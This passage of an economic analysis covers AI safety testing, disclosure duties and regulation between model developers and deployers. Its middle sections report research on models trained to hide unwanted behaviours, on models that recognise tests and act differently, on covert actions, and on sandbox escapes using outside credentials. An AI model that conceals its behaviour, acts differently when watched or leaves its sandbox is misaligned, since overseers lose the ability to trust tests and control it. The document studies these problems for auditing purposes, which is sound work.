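| With a duty to disclose results | $385,000 | $390,000 |
| Without one, once deployers distrust silence | $385,000 | $300,000 |

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, call it paradoxical that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. This result depends on the law being able to uncover secret tests. If it can't, buyers again have reason to suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result.

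If the test were more expensive, at between $45,000 and $90,000 per licence, and the law didn't require disclosure, developers would test if deployers expected them to, but not otherwise. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, use the term "expectation conformity" for parties' tendency to gather as much information as others expect of them. Large customers might therefore increase testing by making it normal to ask for results.

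More testing isn't always better, however. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that raises the value of what is sold from information that only provides advance knowledge. So far, the test in the example has changed only the price. It becomes useful if the deployer can act on the result, perhaps by deciding whether to hire the $30,000 reviewer who catches half of all serious failures.

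The reviewer is worth hiring only for the careless model, where it raises the value from $300,000 to $370,000. A deployer that doesn't know which model it has will hire the reviewer to be safe and get $415,000 of value on average. With the test result, the average rises to $425,000, so the result is worth $10,000.

If the developer has a duty to disclose, it will test when the test costs less than $10,000, which is exactly when testing is worthwhile for the two companies. Without the duty, it would spend as much as $32,500, because it could hide a bad result. Shavell likewise concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on finding things out, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. He thought buyers might need the right to stay silent. For example, a deployer might stop looking for profitable uses if it had to tell the developer about every one it discovered.

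The argument changes if developers already have suspicions about their models. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* examines sellers who know more than buyers even before they investigate. It concludes that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome in this case, and that a voluntary rule can sometimes do better. Take the developers whose spending predicts their type 95 per cent of the time, but without the reviewer. Under a duty to disclose, those that spent $400,000 would pay $5,000 for a test, since they would probably pass. Those that spent $250,000 have the most reason to worry, but they would skip the test and accept $309,000.

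A duty to test would apply to them too. The duty would waste money if the test result changed only the price, but it could be worthwhile if failures also harmed people outside the contract. If each failure cost end users $1,000 that nobody repaid, a careless model would do them $90,000 more harm a year than a careful one. The two companies have no financial reason to consider that harm when they decide whether to test. A regulator that saw the result could require repairs.

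A rule that requires testing also has to specify the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who don't know their own quality and can choose which test to take. It concludes that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a regulator could improve the information buyers get, and reduce wasteful testing, by raising the standard for a pass. A developer left to choose its own safety test might pick one that reveals little to deployers about how safe the model is.

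The incidents of 2026 don't show that any developer deliberately avoided learning about problems. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts voluntarily and has promised to monitor them continuously. But if the law had required companies to report only the incidents they knew about, Anthropic would have had an incentive not to read its transcripts. Requiring companies to review their transcripts would remove that incentive.

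Developers can also limit what outside testers learn. OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but said this was not substantial evidence either way because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. A tight launch schedule would explain the three days just as well as a wish to avoid bad news.

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it because of the results, which is evidence against developers choosing to remain ignorant of faults. Developers need to find faults to fix them, so most internal testing produces more than foreknowledge in Shavell's sense. Developers probably have the strongest incentive to remain ignorant of faults that would be expensive to fix and that customers are unlikely to notice.

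### Measuring the gap

The incidents are known because someone disclosed them, so they can't show how often developers know more than deployers. A better measure would compare forecasts. Before a release, the developer and a group of deployers would each predict how often the model will fail in particular ways, and an outside body would keep the predictions sealed until the results were known. The developer's forecast would have to be private because a public one could also serve as advertising.

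If developers' forecasts were much more accurate than deployers', the lemons argument would be well supported. If both groups forecast badly, contracts should focus on sharing risk. Deployers might also predict failures in their own use better than developers do, which would make warranties harder to design.

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded its predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses the new model to replay earlier conversations and counts the undesirable behaviours. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts.

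The sizes of the predicted rates were less reliable. A blog summary, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5 and the worst errors as a factor of about ten. The failure rates in the running example differ by a factor of ten, so a developer whose forecast had the typical error could easily tell which model it had, but one whose forecast had the worst error could mistake one model for the other. Forecasts are hardest for agents that use tools, because the simulation has to reproduce the files and services they work with.

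Some of OpenAI's advantage may be easy to copy. Williams and his co-authors found that forecasts based on public conversations were still informative, so outsiders could make them without OpenAI's private records. A deployer with good records could replay its own customers' conversations, which would suit its purposes better than public conversations or OpenAI's records. It would still need access to the new model before release to forecast as early as OpenAI.

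Outsiders' forecasts can be wrong. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This doesn't show whether OpenAI knew better than AISI, because that depends on what OpenAI had expected.

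## Do test results predict behaviour in use?

Testing brings careful developers back into the market only if test results help predict failures in use. Suppose the careless model in the running example fails once in 1,000 real conversations but only once in 10,000 test conversations. It then passes any test as often as the careful model does. If half of developers are careful, a deployer who sees a pass still puts the probability that the model is careful at 0.5, however many conversations the test includes. The deployer will pay no more than $390,000, so careful developers, who need $400,000, leave the market again.

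A deployer that doesn't know about this gap would overpay. After 3,000 clean tests, it would think the model 94 per cent likely to be careful and pay up to $469,000. Careful developers would stay in the market, but the models that pass are worth only $390,000 on average, so the deployer would lose $79,000 a year.

Tests are still useful, though, if only some careless models have the gap. If one in five has it, a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure is 80 per cent likely to be careful, and the deployer can pay $444,000. More tests would never raise that probability above 83 per cent, because the careless models with the gap would still pass. Careful developers have to leave only if nearly four in five careless models have the gap.

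A deployer can also discover the gap during use if it notices the careless model's failures, which occur about eight times a month. A deployer that had paid $469,000 for the careless model would lose about $14,000 a month until it noticed the problem and switched. The losses would continue much longer if failures were hard to notice or the contract was hard to leave.

The arithmetic is the same whether a model behaves better in tests because it recognises them or the tests leave out the cases that go wrong, but the remedies are different.

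### Searching for hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an investigator can find behaviour that a model does not disclose when asked. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours. Some flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained half of the versions on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. Many versions disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method on half and a stronger one on the rest.

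The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of unformatted text for the tested model to continue, instead of messages for it to answer. When the investigator had to write the pieces itself, it did no better than with chat, partly because in two-thirds of runs it never tried the technique.

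Most of the improvement was on models that had learned from documents, where the best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a commercial model with a hidden flaw.

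Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did no better than the best questioning tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by nearly 4 points on models with the stronger training. The investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with one of these tools, 1 of 16 with chat alone, and 15 of 16 with each of two questioning tools.

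A deployer with only API access could not have used most of these tools. It could have held conversations with the model and written its standing instructions, which was the baseline condition, with a success rate of 35.5 per cent. It could also have run Petri, an automated program that stages long conversations, but giving the investigator Petri's results lowered the success rate to 30.9 per cent. Prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it, had a success rate of 51.6 per cent with a second model's help, but only some hosts allow it. The best tool needs a host that accepts unformatted text, which chat services normally don't, and the tools that read internal activity need the weights. In this benchmark, having the weights helped mainly because it allowed kinds of prompt that hosts often don't accept.

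Even a weak audit could help in the running example. Suppose that every careless model has a hidden flaw and no careful one does. If the audit never rejects a careful model, it has to catch only 20 per cent of careless ones to keep careful developers in the market, and the investigator reached that rate even on the hardest group. But it made ten guesses about each model, and a deployer wouldn't know which to believe. If the deployer wrongly rejected one careful model in ten, the audit would have to catch 28 per cent of careless ones.

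Real flaws could be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might do better.

### How well models recognise tests

Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but didn't train them to behave better when the models recognised a test. Another possibility is that a model with evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested, behaves well in tests and differently in use.

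Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. The scores depend partly on which model produced the transcripts, because every model was more likely to mistake Claude's conversations for real use. They also measure how well a model recognises tests when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted.

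Standard tests are especially easy for models to recognise. Williams and his co-authors at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each standard test as tests, but only 5.38 per cent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. When the researchers replayed real conversations instead, signs of evaluation awareness appeared at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A deployer that tests a model on its own customers' past conversations should therefore give the model far fewer clues that it is being tested than one that uses a published benchmark.

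### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The best evidence that some models do behave differently comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reviewed in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026). The model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Because they changed the reasoning directly, the result is evidence of causation, not just correlation.

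*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) offers weaker evidence from a benchmark for robot control. Each of its 11 tasks combined an innocent instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as preparing a buffer solution from two bottles that hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Three open-weight models each acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion of a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, was unsafe in 24 per cent of episodes with suspicion and 39 per cent of those without. The setting may explain part of the difference, because suspicion was more common when models gave a single answer than when they controlled the robot step by step, and single answers were safer anyway. Alt found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a test, decided that the test required it to pour the bleach into the acid, and did so.

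Other work has found that awareness of being tested has small effects on behaviour. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing statements of awareness barely changed the answers.

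The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of awareness have different consequences, and that a model is more likely to comply with a request if it thinks its capabilities are being tested. Such a model could look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use. A deployer who knew only the overall rate of awareness would therefore not know whether to adjust the test result up or down.

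Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The improvement may be entirely real, but the test alone can't show how much of it will carry over to use.

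Evaluation awareness matters most for behaviour that a model can choose. A model that misreads a refund policy does so by mistake, so recognising a test wouldn't help it avoid the error unless it also took more care. Evaluation awareness therefore seems unlikely to cause a 90 per cent gap for most failures in the running example. Such a gap is more plausible for a model that takes shortcuts or conceals what it has done.

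### Awareness that the model doesn't express

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model says it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues give an example from AISI. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests and its predecessor 12.5 per cent. Yet the rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 per cent in the predecessor to 2.3 per cent in Opus 4.6. A deployer that saw only the spontaneous mentions in a system card would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

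In principle, researchers could look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. To check whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then used the model's internal activity to try to predict the sign before it appeared. The best versions of three methods had median scores of 0.63 to 0.72 across four sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of the four sets, none did clearly better than chance.

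This was easier than finding awareness that leaves no trace. The sign appeared mostly on exam-style questions, including nearly every question in a well-known test of general knowledge. It appeared on only 5 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how well the methods would detect recognition of a safety test. For now, a deployer or auditor with inside access has no dependable way to rule out unspoken awareness.

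### Narrower safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers and auditors limit their claims to what a test can support. They define the evaluation differential as

rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in realistic conditions

For the careless model with hidden failures, this is 0.0001 − 0.001, or −0.0009. A combined average of test and use results can't show the difference. With equal numbers of each, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

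What a claim is worth then depends on its form, as these examples for the running example show.

| Claim based on a test | What remains if tests and use may differ |
|---|---|
| The model can misquote the refund policy | The claim stands, because the model did it |
| It does so in 1 in 10,000 conversations | The figure holds for the test, but is only a rough guide to use |
| It does so in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations | The claim fails for use if the real rate is 1 in 1,000 |
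| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the difference | The claim stays in doubt until someone can |

An auditor can estimate how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and use by running the same task under test-like and realistic conditions, then removing suspected signs of a test one at a time to see which matter. A deployer can do this through an API, and needs the developer's help only to get evidence from the model's internal activity.

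The proposal applies its method to published reports and doesn't include new measurements. It also depends on the auditor's ability to create realistic conditions. A deployer that can create them might as well rely on the realistic test alone. Comparing that test with another is more useful for judging other people's tests. If a deployer finds that a model fails ten times as often on real conversations as on a published benchmark, it knows how much to discount the benchmark scores in the developer's next system card.

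### Test cases that don't resemble use

A test can also mislead because the deployer tests the wrong thing, even when the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. The SayDo benchmark gave models the same information about each hazard in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated one. Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator.

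The increase came from the open-weight models. DeepSeek's rate rose from 2 to 80 per cent, while the two GPT models never exceeded 10 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no clear trend. In chat, DeepSeek's model looked as safe as the GPT models, so a buyer that tested only in chat could have picked the less safe one. In 73 per cent of unsafe episodes, the models had pointed out the hazard before acting, so ignorance of the hazards doesn't explain most of the unsafe behaviour. The results come from 11 tasks in a simulator, but they are a warning to a deployer that tests a model on customers' questions and then lets it issue refunds.

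The deployer needs realistic tests, because more tests of the wrong kind would only make it more confident in a wrong estimate. The details of the test environment can matter more than the choice of conversations. Williams and his co-authors predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The real figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error, worse than the factor of ten in the blog summary of their work. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their simulation and the real service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

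A simple way to forecast how common each behaviour will be is to assume that its rate will be the same as with the previous model. Their method was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of 20 behaviours, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. A deployer replacing one version of a model with the next can therefore learn a good deal from its records of the old version.

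Outsiders can use less realistic data if they need only a rough answer. Forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent records. With an error of that size, outsiders could usually still tell the careful and careless models apart.

The deployer should also test the model through the channel it will use. When a request triggered Fable 5's safety filter, the API returned a refusal, but in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the request, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a test of one may not show how the other behaves.

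Inside access does little to make test cases more representative, because the developer doesn't know the deployer's customers. Monitoring helps more, because it shows what customers ask and provides material for the next test.

### Failures that need rare conditions

Even a perfectly representative test will probably miss a failure that depends on a rare condition. Suppose the careless model's only serious failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and costs $200,000 each time. The deployer's expected loss is the same $200,000 a year as before, but 3,000 realistic tests have only a 3 per cent chance of including the failure. Williams and his co-authors acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

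Running more tests helps only in proportion to their number, and soon becomes too expensive. Choosing the right tests helps far more. A few would be enough if the deployer knew which condition triggered the behaviour, but that condition is hard to think of. In AuditBench, the investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered the models that were positive only towards Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to claim to be one.

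Access beyond ordinary chat may help. One AuditBench tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing. None of the tools that read internal activity helped find this behaviour. A developer can also search its training data for unusual patterns, which a deployer can't do.

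Monitoring catches a rare failure only after it happens, and a single deployer might wait a year for the first one. A developer with 1,000 similar customers could expect nearly three a day, so it could warn most of them in time. Monitoring can also change a developer's view of risk. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests.

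### Updates after the test

Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that a test result applies only to the version tested, and a service can change even when the model's name doesn't. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical bad behaviour varied more while a model was in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may account for some of this variation, and customers also change what they ask.

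Testing before signing, however extensive or realistic, cannot detect later changes to the model. The deployer has to test again after updates, and whether this saves money depends on how often updates go wrong. Suppose the developer updates the model every two months. An update that made a careful model careless would cost the deployer $30,000 over those two months, even if the next update fixed the problem. A test of 1,000 conversations costs $2,000 and would expose the careless model 63 per cent of the time. If the deployer could then return to the old version, retesting would save money, ignoring the cost of false alarms, when more than about one update in ten went wrong.

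Monitoring reduces the need to retest. If the deployer would notice the extra failures within a month without a test, a bad update would cost it only $15,000, and the test would be worth its price only if more than about one in five updates were bad. Inside access could help before the update arrives, because the developer can compare the two versions and tell deployers what has become worse.

Retesting is much cheaper when the deployer knows where failures cluster. If they all occur in refund disputes, the deployer can run 30 test disputes for $60 and expose the careless model 96 per cent of the time. The test would be worth running even if only one update in 300 went wrong. A careful model would fail it about a quarter of the time, but repeating it costs only another $60. An update can also cause failures in conversations that used to go well, so the deployer would still need to monitor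 conversations other than refund disputes.

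## Would visible safety be enough?

If every deployer could see a model's true failure rate before signing and monitor it afterwards at no cost, a developer could no longer pass off a careless model as a careful one. In the running example, the deployer would license the careful model for about $420,000, and both companies would gain.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use full information as a benchmark. If markets work well, and companies and customers know how much harm to expect from a product, we would expect companies to invest as much in its safety as is best for society. Customers will pay more for a safer product, so a company recovers what it spends on safety whenever the harm prevented outweighs the expense. This assumes that customers act sensibly on what they know, which the people in Erlei and colleagues' experiment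 often didn't do even with full information.

The benchmark can fail even when everyone has full information and acts on it. Some of the harm may fall on people outside the deal, and the developer and deployer may each receive too small a share of the gain from their own safety work.

### Harm to people outside the deal

In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because of a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A buyer who knew about the fault could refuse the car or pay less for it, but a pedestrian has no such choice. Askell and colleagues give a similar example from AI. When a court system buys software to predict which defendants are safe to release before trial, a biased prediction mostly harms the defendants.

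The same thing can happen in the running example if the careful developer's costs are $440,000 instead of $400,000. The careful model is then worth $40,000 a year to the two companies together and the careless one $50,000, so they will choose the careless model even though both can see that it causes 90 more failures. If each failure also costs an end user $1,000 that nobody repays, the careless model does users $90,000 more harm a year. That exceeds the companies' $10,000 gain and leaves society $80,000 a year worse off. The companies' choice is bad for society whenever the unpaid harm is more than about $111 per failure.

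Publishing the failure rates would help some of these people. A bank would have a reason to pay for a safer model because its customers could move to another bank. But defendants can't choose another court, and future generations can't act on the information at all. Liability could make companies pay for some of the remaining harm, but Askell and colleagues doubt that it would cover harm spread thinly across many people, such as a general loss of trust in online sources.

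Competition between developers may add to the problem. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins a lasting advantage, each developer has a reason to spend less time on safety, and its rivals have a reason to follow. They could all end up in about the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues stress that this depends on the first company gaining at least a moderate advantage, and that later entrants often do better.

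### Two companies share the gain

Both the developer and the deployer can make a model safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when they work in turn on the same product and share the revenue. Nothing about the product's safety is hidden in their simplest model, which goes as follows:

1. A regulator announces any minimum safety levels.
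2. The companies agree that the developer will receive a share δ of the revenue.
3. The developer raises the model's safety from 0 to β₀.
4. The deployer sees β₀ and raises safety to β₁.
5. The product earns *r* for each unit of final safety, and the companies divide the money.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their profits are

developer's profit = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

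deployer's profit = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. The cost rises with the square of the improvement, so each further step is more expensive than the last.

Without regulation, the deployer does best by adding (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁ to whatever safety level it receives. The developer foresees this and chooses β₀ = δ*r*/2*c*₀.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally, *r* is 4 and both cost parameters are 1. Each company then adds 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2, and earns a profit of 3. If each added 2 units instead, total safety would be 4 and each would earn a profit of 4. They don't, because an extra unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue but the company that provides it receives only 2. Even if they promised each other to add more, each would gain by adding less than it promised.

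### How a weak rule can reduce safety

A regulator might respond by requiring the deployer's finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8. This rule would lower safety from its current level of 2 to 1.8. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 1.8 whatever the developer contributes, so the developer can contribute nothing and leave all the work to the deployer. The table compares this rule with some others, again with an equal split.

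| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the deployer | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 for the deployer | 0.55 | 2.45 | 3 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 2 for the developer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 for the developer and 4 for the deployer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Laufer and colleagues give exact conditions for this backfiring. If θ is the minimum level for the deployer, the least the developer can contribute without driving the deployer away is

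max(0, θ − √((1 − δ)*r*θ/*c*₁))

For a minimum of 1.8, the expression after the comma is 1.8 − √3.6, or about −0.1, so the deployer will take part even if the developer contributes nothing. The rule backfires if the minimum is below the unregulated level and the developer earns more by contributing as little as possible. Both hold here, because 1.8 is less than 2 and the developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6. In this example, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 backfires.

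The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire. In a later version of the paper, they let the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and find that backfiring remains possible whenever the companies would put some money into both without regulation.

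### Rules for both companies

Strong rules for the developer and the deployer can make both better off, as the last row of the table shows. The developer is willing to do more safety work because it knows the deployer can't respond by doing less, and the deployer gets a safer model to start from. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

Weak rules for both can still backfire. With minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1.9 for the deployer, the developer does only the required 0.5 and the product stops at 1.9. In this example, the problem disappears if the developer has to contribute at least 1, the amount it would contribute without regulation. A rule for the developer alone never backfires in the model, but the developer pays for the improvement while the deployer gets most of the benefit.

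Bargaining over the split doesn't reliably prevent backfiring either. Suppose the companies know about the deployer's minimum of 1.8 and choose the split that gives them the highest combined profit. The developer then takes about 89 per cent of the revenue, each company adds 0.9, and safety is still 1.8. If they instead choose the split that maximises the product of their profits, a standard model of bargaining due to John Nash, they cut the developer's share to 20 per cent. The developer then no longer gains by contributing nothing, and safety stays at 2. With a minimum of 1.96, however, safety falls with either kind of bargain.

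When rules for both companies fix what each must contribute, as in the last row, bargaining mostly just divides the profit.

### Deployers that compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. In his model, one developer supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. The developer first invests in safety training. Each deployer then bargains with the developer over the fee, adds its own safety training and decides how much to sell. Only the deployers lose money when accidents happen.

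Safety depends on the amount of training data. The developer's data helps every deployer but is less relevant to each one's work. In a simple case of the model, if the developer collects *n* units and a deployer adds *k*, the deployer's accident cost for each unit it sells is

*b*/(*k* + √*n*)

where *b* measures how expensive accidents are. Each extra unit of data helps less than the one before, but costs the same to collect. A deployer therefore aims for a fixed total and collects whatever the developer hasn't supplied.

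Competition raises that total. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. It counts the extra sales as a gain and ignores the rivals' loss. With five deployers whose products are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each aims for about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, but about 3 per cent less than would be best if customers' gains also counted. With more than seven such deployers, investment exceeds that second level too.

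The developer may invest too little because it bargains over the fee after it has paid for the safety training. Suppose that five deployers each aim for a total of 20 units, that the developer can collect data for a quarter of what it costs a deployer, and that the fee is a flat subscription worth half of the deployer's gain from using the model. The developer collects 25 units, which are worth √25 = 5 to each deployer, and each deployer collects the other 15. The same level of safety would cost the least if the developer collected 100 units, worth 10 to each deployer, and each deployer collected the other 10. The deployers would gain by paying the developer to do this, but each one bargains separately.

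The developer's under-investment therefore makes safety about 8 per cent more expensive in this case, but it doesn't make the products less safe. It would lower safety only if the deployers had stopped adding their own data.

Now suppose a regulator requires each deployer to reach a total of 18. This would change nothing, because if the developer contributed less, the deployers would make up the difference to reach 20 even without the rule. A minimum above 20 would raise safety, though a very strict one might lead deployers to give up on AI.

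### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. But competition is not essential to the difference, because even a deployer with no rivals would aim for a fixed total if it had the costs in Tsoy's model, so a minimum below that total would have no effect. The disagreement comes from two other assumptions, and changing either one in Laufer and colleagues' model would prevent backfiring.

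One difference is how the deployer responds to a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated deployer adds 1 unit of safety to whatever it receives. If the developer does less, the final product is less safe and earns less, which discourages the developer from cutting back. A required minimum of 1.8 removes that discouragement because the deployer must make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers make up the shortfall even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back.

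The other is what the developer's income depends on. Laufer and colleagues give it a share of the revenue, which doesn't fall when the deployer has to spend more on safety. Tsoy gives it a share of what the deployer gains after paying for its own safety work. Suppose the developer in Laufer and colleagues' example received a fixed fee, agreed after its investment, equal to half of what remains of the deployer's revenue after safety costs. The deployer would then keep all the revenue from any extra safety, so it would add 2 units to the developer's 1. With a minimum of 2.7, just below the new total of 3, a developer that contributed nothing would earn about 1.8, compared with 3 if it contributed 1 unit, because the deployer's higher safety costs would leave less to share.

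Real licences don't match either assumption exactly. A developer that charges by the token doesn't directly bear a deployer's safety costs, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model, but a deployer with high safety costs may use the AI model less or switch to another. Deployers' responses also vary. The deployer in the running example would hire a $30,000 reviewer for the careless AI model but not for the careful one, which is closer to Tsoy's model. A deployer that installs the same filter on every AI model it buys is closer to Laufer and colleagues' model.

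A regulator unsure which model is right has some reason to start with the developer, because a safety minimum for the developer alone doesn't reduce safety in either model. In Tsoy's model, a moderate minimum for the developer also raises the industry's profit as long as deployers are still adding data, since the developer can do more of the work cheaply. But he assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. A very strict rule could also drive the developer out of the market.

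### What better information could cure

Developers under-invest in safety partly because deployers won't pay for care they can't see. Better information could fix that part of the problem, which in the running example costs the two companies $30,000 a year on each licence and causes 90 extra failures.

Information could also help the companies share the gain, but only if they could prove in court how much each had contributed. A developer and a deployer could then sign a contract that required safety levels of 2 and 4, with penalties for falling short, and wouldn't need a regulator to enforce it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their results can be read as showing that a fixed percentage of revenue is a poor contract. A contract that required safety levels would be harder to write in Tsoy's market, because the developer's work benefits every deployer and each would prefer the others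 to pay for it.

Information about safety doesn't protect people who can neither choose the product nor get compensation for harm. Tsoy shows that when this harm is counted, it can be hard to judge how much safety is best. Safer models cause less harm per use, but they also make deployers' products cheaper to supply, so people use those products more. If a large share of the harm can't be prevented by safety training, the harm from extra use could outweigh the reduction in harm per use.

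### Data that would decide between the models

Neither paper tests its predictions on data from real companies. The most useful data would show what deployers do when a developer releases a safer model. Researchers could run the same safety tests on the developer's model and on several deployers' finished products, before and after the release, and record what each deployer spends on filters, reviewers and further training. If deployers kept spending the same and their products' safety improved as much as the model's, that would support Laufer and colleagues. If deployers cut their spending and their products stayed about as safe as before, that would support Tsoy.

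Licence contracts would show whether a developer's fee falls when a deployer has to spend more on safety. Since many of these contracts are confidential, researchers might need a regulator or a large group of deployers to collect them.

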